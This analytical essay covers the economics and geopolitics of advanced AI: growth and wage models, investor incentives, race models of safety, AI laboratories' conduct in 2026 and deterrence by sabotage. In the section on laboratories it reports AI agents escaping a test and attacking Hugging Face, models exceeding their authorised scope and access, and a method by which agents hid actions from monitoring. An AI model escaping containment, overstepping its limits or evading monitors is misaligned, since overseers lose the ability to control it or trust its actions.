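Firms could buy computers to do the work of people. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of enough computing power to match one person at about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saves a fifth of its income would grow by more than 30 per cent a year, even without new inventions. The $15,000 estimate assumes that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second. If the true number is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. However, they expected the cost of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in about eight years.

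The next argument also considers research. Returns to research in the whole economy are too low to cause explosive growth on their own, but if machines can replace workers, extra output also funds more machines. Growth then accelerates if doubling all the machines would raise output by at least 60 per cent, which is an undemanding condition.

Automation could cause a large one-off jump in output even if some bottlenecks remain. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of all tasks, machines do the rest almost without limit, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If all workers move to the remaining tenth, output rises 100-fold, which over 17 years is about 31 per cent a year. If people still have to do half of the tasks, output rises only fourfold, or about 8.5 per cent a year over the same period. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good evidence on what share would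 remain, and that in 2023 all the world's computers could have run at most about 100 million AI workers.

They also consider nine objections and think none decisive. On regulation, they point out that between the 1780s and the 1840s smugglers defeated England's ban on the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to keep the machines to itself, whereas a government worried about AI might restrict its use at home. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson, who had earlier found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility, tentatively said 30 per cent.

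Both estimates can be right, because Acemoglu's is about ten years of fairly limited AI and Erdil and Besiroglu's is about AI that can do nearly everything. OpenAI reports that AI now completes research tasks that take its staff days, which suggests that Acemoglu's list of tasks AI can do is already too short. But the list would have to grow from covering a fifth of the economy to covering nearly all of it before Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations applied.

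### Productivity and jobs in 2026

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, since AI has changed it more than most work. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. People still have to decide what to build, test the software and persuade others to use it.

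The study can't settle whether the elasticity is low enough to prevent the huge jump that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, because that depends on how much of the work is coding, which is unknown. If coding and everything else carry equal weight, a 2.8-fold increase in coding and a 1.3-fold increase in releases imply an elasticity of about 0.3, which is low enough. But if coding is only a quarter of the job, the same figures imply an elasticity of about 1.

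Productivity growth in the American economy as a whole did pick up. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at about 2.7 per cent for 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Part of his evidence was a revision that cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that fewer workers than first estimated had produced the same output. The figure covers only one year, and as of July the tracker at Brynjolfsson's Stanford laboratory showed no break in the growth of labour productivity.

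Use of generative AI at work was still limited in 2025. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, first published in *The Economist*, the share of working hours involving it rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If AI makes those hours 30 per cent more productive, the increase adds about half a per cent to output. AI could therefore explain a good part of the faster growth, if workers used the time saved to produce more.

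Official output figures also omit much of the value of free services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, 54 per cent more than a year earlier. The increase is about 0.2 per cent of national output. That is several times the 0.04 percentage points a year that Nordhaus once calculated for personal use of the internet, but adding it to official output would not reveal explosive growth.

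A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes financial markets as highly responsive to news about AI, while output and employment show limited signs of a broad transformation. Investors may be right about the future, since share prices should rise before profits arrive.

The clearest sign of a possible effect on employment is among young workers. In June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found only modest differences overall between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but a noticeable gap among workers aged 22 to 25. An August update to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, put employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. A gap of this size could easily go unnoticed in the national figures. The age group makes up 7.4 per cent of employment in the Stanford sample, so even if half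 of them worked in the most exposed jobs, the shortfall would be 0.7 per cent of all jobs.

Rival explanations include the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, excess hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law in 2022 that made it more expensive to employ programmers. These all came shortly before or around the release of ChatGPT, and programming is one of the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm in their original 2025 paper, but this doesn't rule out a shock that makes firms cut programmers in particular.

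Two pieces of evidence favour AI as the explanation. First, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment trends in an occupation were related to how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they used it to assist their own work. There is no obvious reason why interest rates would produce that difference, although firms may cut routine junior jobs first in any downturn. Second, the gap appears to have grown from 13 per cent in the first version of the paper to 19 per cent a year later, even though Congress reversed the tax change for American research in July 2025. If taxes were the main cause, the gap should have started to narrow.

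### Wages as automation approaches 100 per cent

Automation pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, since the economy needs more of them to go with the cheaper automated ones. It also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model both effects and find that wages first rise and then fall.

A much smaller version of their model has one worker and nine machines, each as productive as the worker at any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the worker has to do a share *f* of the tasks, output is 1/[*f*² + (1 − *f*)²/9]. The wage is the extra output per unit of labour added, for a small increase in labour, and it equals output squared times *f* squared.

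| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about two-thirds of the tasks. When they can do 90 per cent, the wage is back to its starting level, although output is ten times as high. From that point on, an extra worker adds exactly as much output as an extra machine.

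More machines can delay the fall in wages. With 99 machines instead of nine, the wage at 90 per cent automation is about 30 instead of 1, because the work that only humans can do is extremely scarce. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages can fall if automation is too fast, even if it never reaches every task. At full automation, the wage in the example is 1 however many machines there are.

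Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within five years and within 20, the two ends of the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In both simulations, wages collapse before automation is complete. Slowing automation would help workers considerably, but output would fall further and further below its potential. Wages can rise forever only if there is an endless supply of harder tasks that machines have not yet learned to do.

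This contradicts Nordhaus, in whose simulation wages are growing by 200 per cent a year after 80 years, even as labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages rise because his machines never become perfect substitutes for people. When he lets machines replace unskilled workers completely, those workers' wages fall along with the price of the machines. He cites the precedent of "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand in the nineteenth century, until mechanical calculators made them unnecessary.

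Pascual Restrepo, another Yale economist, studies where wages end up. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. Bottleneck work might include reducing existential risks, according to a passage quoted in Fortune (2026). Live music is perhaps supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

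So people can keep their jobs after AGI arrives, but their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages in his model are higher than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If better software later halves the computing power needed for a person's work, that person's wage can fall. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms. They say his results apply to a world with abundant computing power, which could be a long way off even after someone builds an AGI.

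### Who owns the machines

When wages stop growing with output, incomes depend on who owns the machines. Suppose an economy has 100 people and 99,900 machines, and each person and each machine produces 1 unit of output. If everyone owns an equal share of the machines, each person has an income of 1,000. If one person owns all the machines, the technology and total output are the same, but that person receives 99,901 and the other 99 receive 1 each.

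A capital share near 100 per cent therefore needn't mean great inequality, though it would if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht also warns against assuming that labour's share will reach zero. He wants to derive that share from the supply of and demand for capital. For example, if capital becomes so plentiful that its return falls quickly, its owners may not end up with everything. The return can't fall this way in the example above, where each extra machine produces as much as the last.

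The ecologist Salvador Pueyo disputes the assumption in most of this literature that owners, at least, will be fine. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagines superintelligent machines that do exactly what markets reward, in a world where governments hardly interfere. A firm grows mainly by reinvesting what remains of its output after wages, payments to owners, depreciation and taxes, so competition favours the firms that keep the most. Once machines make the decisions, owners no longer contribute anything, so a firm that pays them nothing should outgrow one that pays them.

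If two firms both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital, but one pays a quarter of its earnings to its owners and the other reinvests everything, the second will be more than eight times as big after 50 years. Pueyo compares owners in such an economy to parasites on an organism that is cleverer than they are. Parasites in nature make up for high death rates by breeding quickly, which shareholders can't do. Eventually firms might sell mostly to other firms, and the economy could keep growing without benefiting any human.

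He also disputes that a tiny share of an enormous economy would make everyone rich. If most of the growth is in online services while food remains limited by land and energy, people with a tiny share of total income will have to bid for food against much richer buyers, and might be able to buy only a tiny share of it. He cites the role of biofuel demand in recent famines.

Pueyo's point about food is stronger than his point about owners. A firm that pays no dividends still belongs to its shareholders, and their shares become more valuable as it grows. Berkshire Hathaway has paid no dividend since 1967, and its shareholders have done very well. But shareholders have to sell shares or receive a payment to spend any of that wealth. Pueyo's process would dispossess them only if firms without human owners won most of the market or the law stopped protecting their claims.

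Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, a deliberate move away from competition and the pursuit of growth. He thinks the rich might support it once they realise they are in danger too. They would have to believe a thought experiment with extreme assumptions, but part of it can be tested now. Charitable foundations control some large companies, including Bosch and Carlsberg. If having owners who want to spend the profits seriously handicaps a company, foundation-controlled companies that pay out little should be steadily taking market share from their rivals.

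## Why firms would build it

Pueyo's argument starts after companies have handed their decisions to superintelligent machines. Before that, somebody has to pay for the first of those machines, which might kill the people who paid. Miller argued in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, his chapter for the 2012 volume, that this danger may not frighten investors away and could even make the money easier to raise.

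### Miller's argument

Miller imagines a company that tries to build an AGI, with three possible results: the company fails and its investors lose their money, it succeeds and makes them rich, or the machine goes through an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless. He calls the last result "foom", a word he takes from Yudkowsky. It covers both human extinction and a world of such plenty that nobody needs savings.

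If a project has a 10 per cent chance of success and failure means bankruptcy, an investor who could keep a dollar safe at home needs a payout of more than $10 to justify investing it. If failure instead kills everyone, the dollar kept at home also becomes worthless in nine cases out of ten. The investor's choice then matters only if the project succeeds, so any payout above $1 is better than keeping the dollar.

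More generally, if *p* is the chance of success and *b* the chance of bankruptcy, an investor who doesn't mind risk needs more than 1 + *b*/*p* dollars back for each dollar invested if the project succeeds. The formula doesn't include the chance of foom. In one example, Miller compares a project with an even chance of riches or bankruptcy to one with a 1 per cent chance of each and a 98 per cent chance of foom. Both need to pay just over $2 per dollar invested if they succeed.

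Investors would also be indifferent between a project whose explosion would create a paradise and one whose explosion would kill everyone, if the odds and profits were otherwise the same. If the deadly design were slightly cheaper, it would attract more money.

A safe design could even make it harder for a company to attract investors. Suppose that the company, once it has its AGI, can either set off an intelligence explosion or keep the machine as a source of profit. If the explosion would lead to paradise, everyone at the company would choose it, and the investors' shares would earn them nothing. The company could promise beforehand to choose profit, but nobody would believe it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them can't bind itself to keep it. Miller concludes that the company might deliberately make its software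 incompatible with known methods for building a friendly AGI. Investors could then trust it not to want an explosion, but an accidental one would be more likely to kill everyone.

Miller explains the effect of competition with a story about rivals who each summon a genie and choose how strong to make it. A weak genie is useless and an uncontrollable one destroys the world, but nobody knows how strong is too strong. Suppose there is an even chance that strong genies are safe, and that if they are not, there is an 80% chance that some rival's genie will destroy the world. A summoner's own choice matters only if no rival's genie does so. The probability that strong genies are safe and the world survives the rivals is 0.5, and the probability that they are dangerous and it still survives is 0.1. Each summoner should therefore act as if there were a 5 in 6 chance that strong genies are safe, and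 make a stronger one than he would if he had no rivals. If riches are worth less when several companies get them, competition also shrinks the prize, so Miller finds the overall effect ambiguous.

Miller expected little help from governments. He thought regulation would be too expensive for any advanced country, and that small groups of programmers could work in secret anyway. The point about small groups looks weaker now that the most advanced AI needs data centres costing billions. He put more hope in charities, whose research could make the safer designs cheaper.

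### Hanson's comment and other objections

In his reply in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Hanson accepts Miller's logic but finds it extreme to assume that a single public company develops the entire system in one go and succeeds before anyone can react. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview by MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, Hanson later said that he expects an industry in which each firm improves a small part of the product a little at a time. Miller conceded that the history of technology supports Hanson, and that his own chapter is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is sufficiently unlikely.

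The industry in 2026 is somewhere between the two. Several firms build complete systems, as Miller imagined, but they improve them in steps.

Hanson also thought that a private company was more likely than a public one to try something so ambitious. American private firms made 54.5 per cent of non-residential fixed investment in 2007, and responded about 3.5 times as strongly as public firms to new opportunities. In 83.2 per cent of these private firms, the manager is a controlling shareholder, who would think about scenarios in which money loses its value. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, but Google's laboratory belongs to a public company, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

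A controlling owner would surely reject the project with a 98 per cent chance of foom if foom meant death. But he would count only his own death and the deaths of people he cares about, so he might still accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

Small investors care about survival too, but each has almost no influence on it. Suppose one person's refusal to invest lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and people value their lives at $10 million each. The refusal is worth one cent to the investor and about $80 million to humanity. Miller told MIRI that the effect of refusing may be exactly zero, because somebody else will usually supply the money.

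A bigger gap in his argument is that people can spend their money instead of investing it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone will die, a dollar invested in anything is useful only one time in ten, but a dollar spent on a holiday this summer is useful now. Someone choosing between the holiday and the AI company again needs more than $10 back for each dollar invested. Fear of extinction should therefore reduce total investment and make it harder for every company to raise money, although the dangerous AI company would keep its advantage over the others.

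Liability gives a company little reason to prevent damage beyond what the company is worth. If a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the firm can expect to pay at most $10 billion. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. For smaller harms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when damage is delayed or hard to trace. Regulators can act before an accident, which courts seldom do, but regulators need to know what the companies are building.

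Other owners could favor or oppose slowing down, depending on what else they own. A pension fund with equal stakes in three rival laboratories gains nothing when one takes customers from another, and it also owns shares in the companies that an AI accident would damage, so it should want all three to slow down together. But shareholders who own shares in only one laboratory may object if it slows down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, includes directors' duties to their companies among the legal risks of slowing down.

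### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of the competition Miller described. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

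A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival with the same safety level *s*. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

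More rivals therefore mean less safety. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so it can be careful only if it is well ahead. Halving *e* lowers the risk from 60 to 20 per cent for five teams that don't know their capabilities.

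More teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to what the others do. The first AI determines the outcome, and every team feels the same enmity toward the others. Precautions only slow a team down, although in a real market they might also attract customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for all the firms. A company that expects to suffer most from its own accidents has more reason to be careful.

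*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players tended to develop AI less safely when they fell behind. This agrees with the prediction about weak teams, but players in a short game have far less to lose than a company does.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster can happen only while the leading AI is ahead of it. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5 per cent, both firms do better by slowing down once racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5 per cent a year. But each would still like to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms race, and at high risk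 they keep pace with safety research without any government telling them to. At risks in between, both patterns are stable.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, secrecy makes restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, but they studied information about ability, and the teams in their model had no chance to respond to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, each keeps going, hoping its rivals will give up first.

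*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. A laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, and it also wants to take the commercial prize from its rivals. In Gan's example, three laboratories race from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 per cent. If a lottery decided who got the prize, the chance would be 12 per cent even without a common rule, so most of the danger comes from the contest for the prize.

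The example can't show that laboratories are racing. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by other forecasters and set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the speed he had assumed.

### Incumbents, newcomers and profits

Race models start with companies already in the race, and innovation theory helps to explain who enters and when. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that an established firm gains less than a newcomer from a new product that replaces the firm's old one. If the firm earns 10 a year now and would earn 12 from the new product, it gains 2, whereas a newcomer would gain 12. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added in 1982 that this changes when a newcomer is about to launch. If competition would cut the established firm's profit to 4, launching first is worth 8 to it, the difference between 12 and 4.

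Google's behaviour fits both ideas. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but the company kept its chatbots from the general public until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google may have waited partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. Whatever its reasons, the firm with less to lose went first, which is discouraging for safety. After ChatGPT's release, Google declared a "code red" and hurried to catch up. Three years later, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI declared its own code red after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important tests, and postponed work on advertising and shopping to improve ChatGPT.

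Inventors often fail to keep the profits from their inventions. Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. David Teece argued in 1986 that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits go to whoever owns the things needed to sell it, such as factories and distribution. His best-known example is the British company EMI, which pioneered the CT scanner but lost the market to larger medical firms. Patents have not prevented AI firms from copying each other's ideas, and Google could profit from a rival's idea because it has its own chips and, according to *AI Roundup 147*, 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app.

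If AI follows this pattern, companies would gain less from being first than race models assume, and would have less reason to take risks to get there. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. A superintelligence might break the pattern by designing its owner's factories and running its owner's sales. But safety depends on what executives believe they would gain from being first while they are still building the AI.

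### What the laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This closely fits the race model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

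OpenAI's pauses are harder to classify. In July hundreds of its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September another model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

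A company in a race can pause for this long without losing much of its chance of winning. In Gan's example, three evenly matched laboratories each have a 33.3 per cent chance of the prize, and one that is delayed by 11 days still has a 32.7 per cent chance. The pauses also protected OpenAI itself from lawsuits and stolen software, but they were still useful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found and fixed previously unknown flaws during the September pause. It also says that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

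OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Giving up a flagship release is hard to explain as part of a race for customers, although customers may not want a product that goes beyond its instructions. Withholding a model from the public doesn't necessarily slow the research behind it.

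On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were much less capable. Fudenberg and Koh would predict this change of mind as the risk rises and restraint becomes possible.

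A company can also support a common limit while racing. Each company in Gan's model would gain from a rule that bound all of them, but would break the same rule if it were voluntary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already written in a joint statement that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

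International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that in the first days of October Anthropic launched a cheaper model, OpenAI a new interface and Google an office assistant. These launches show that firms were still competing for customers, but they are weak evidence about the speed of research on the most advanced models.

The White House agreement that six companies signed in September requires safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan calculates that if every laboratory had to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would race harder.

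An agreement among AI firms to slow development might be illegal. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that it could count under American competition law as a deal between rivals to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A lawsuit in California already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of making such a deal, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The plaintiffs say that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

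The best evidence of restraint came on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work. A company that cared only about winning would not choose to delay research itself.

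Anthropic still gave up fairly little by delaying. A six-week delay would lower a laboratory's chance of the prize in Gan's example from 33.3 to 31.1 per cent, and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, too late to lower the price of those shares. Amodei used the essay to ask for federal laws that would bind his rivals too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people.

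Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in September whether such calls were a safety measure or a strategic retreat, and recalled that pressure from Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Anthropic's conduct in January should help answer the question, because extending the delay while a rival pulls ahead would be hard to explain as strategy.

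### Companies with unusual owners

Most of these models treat the competitors as identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes a race between two players who learn about safety at the same rate, and lists this as a limitation. Real laboratories have very different owners. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Before its share sale, Anthropic gave the power to elect most of its directors to a trust with no financial stake in the company. Google's founders hold most of the votes in its parent company.

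Business scholars have hardly studied whether such arrangements make a laboratory more careful. The best-known case suggests that formal control may not be enough. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff, who could have taken much of the company's value with them, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

AI laboratories are too few for a statistical comparison, but other dangerous industries have more companies. A foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, while ordinary shareholders own most of its rivals. Researchers could compare how quickly drug companies of each type stop a trial or withdraw a product after the first signs of harm. They could also interview directors at AI laboratories about decisions to delay a model, and ask who could have overruled those decisions.

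Miller's claim about investors would be easier to test. An experimenter could ask people to choose between a savings account and shares in an imaginary AI company with a 10 per cent chance of success. Half would read that failure would bankrupt the company, and the other half that it would end the world. If Miller is right, the second group should accept a much lower return on the shares.

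## Politics: rivalry between states and power within them

Amodei wants federal laws that would slow down his competitors as well as his own company. But a government that slows its own laboratories must also consider foreign rivals, and it may care more about the laboratories than about the voters who want them slowed. Political scientists have theories about both problems. One explains why states fight when a deal would be better for both, and the other explains why rulers serve the people they rule.

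### A deal that nobody can keep

War kills people and destroys property, so if two states can divide what they are fighting over, some division will leave both better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments fight anyway and gives two main answers.

One reason governments fail to compromise is that they have secrets and reasons to lie about them. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. The Russians expected to win easily, so they refused to compromise. Japan couldn't correct them, because they wouldn't have believed a claim that it was stronger than they thought, and explaining its war plan would have helped them defeat Japan. A government with a new AI cyberweapon would have a similar difficulty, since demonstrating the weapon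 could show the victim which flaw to repair.

The other answer is the commitment problem, which Miller also saw between an AI company and its investors. Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 1 a year for ten years. Each loses 1 if they go to war, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning 10, so war is worth 4 to each on average, while an equal split would give each 5.

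Now suppose that one state is about to gain a lead that will cut the other's chance of winning a war to 0.1 from the second year. The declining state can get at most 1 in the first year. In the second year, its rival could expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 from a war and won't settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 1.9 of the remaining 9. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.9 to the declining state, and it does better by attacking now.

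The rising state would like to avoid this by promising an equal split for all ten years. But in the second year, keeping the promise would be worth 4.5 to it and fighting 7.1, so the other side has no reason to believe the promise.

| Declining state's later chance of winning | War now | Peace, on the best terms its rival would accept | Peace, if its rival sets the later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
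| 0.1 | 4 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.46 | 4 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

If the later chance is 0.4, peace on the best terms is worth 5.6, so war makes no sense. The last column is closer to Fearon's model, in which the rising state sets the terms and concedes only as much as it must. On those terms, war makes sense even at 0.4.

The table shows that the lead has to be large. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain other failures of this kind, such as attacks by states that gain from striking first.

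The lead must also last long enough for the leader to win a war with it. In the model, that victory is then permanent. A country whose language models are six months ahead has such a lead only if its government can do something decisive in six months.

Finally, the declining state has to foresee its rival's lead. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that there should be no war if the declining state can see everything. It can threaten to attack as soon as its rival starts building. The rival would get 4 from that war and 5 from not building, so it doesn't build.

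War therefore requires uncertainty. If a state only suspects its rival of a secret build-up, peace is worth 5 to it when the suspicion is wrong and 2.9 when it is right. War becomes the better choice once the state puts the chance of a build-up above about 48 per cent, so it could easily attack a country that was building nothing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended.

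*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it, mainly because of the commitment problem. This seems right if governments expect superintelligence to bring a large and lasting advantage. But a government that expects only another useful technology has no reason to attack, even if that expectation is wrong.

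### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known strategy built on this reasoning is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will sabotage any rival AI project that might escape control or give its owner permanent dominance, and that fear of sabotage should stop states from starting such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

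A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then recruit insiders or hack the training process so that the finished AI performed badly, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If this failed, it could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary, because training runs go wrong by accident often enough to hide a hacker's work. They also think defence is impractical. Putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

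They reject a crash programme to build superintelligence first, which a US congressional commission has recommended. China could see the site from space and would not wait for the Americans to finish. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because nobody could verify it and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

The objection about verification also applies to their own plan, since a saboteur has to know what the rival is doing. If spies can learn enough to choose a target, they can probably learn enough to catch a state breaking a treaty. MAIM still has an advantage, because a state can punish a rival without waiting for anyone to agree that the rival has cheated.

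In the example above, if sabotage always worked and reduced the attacker's payoff by 0.2, a state that used it would stay equal with its rival and end up with 4.8. A 10 per cent suspicion would then be enough to justify sabotage. Sabotage with such a small downside makes war less likely, but it makes attacks on harmless projects more likely unless the victim can retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to protect ordinary data centres, perhaps by AIs that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules. Satellites could not replace these inspections, because a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are used to serve customers or to design better AI.

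*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but expects it to slow AI down, not stop it for good. It also points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But they also want AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and thieves, and much of that security would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

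The history of nuclear weapons gives MAIM mixed support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, which fits the theory. But it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States and China can now both retaliate, so secret sabotage of AI projects is much more plausible than an air strike.

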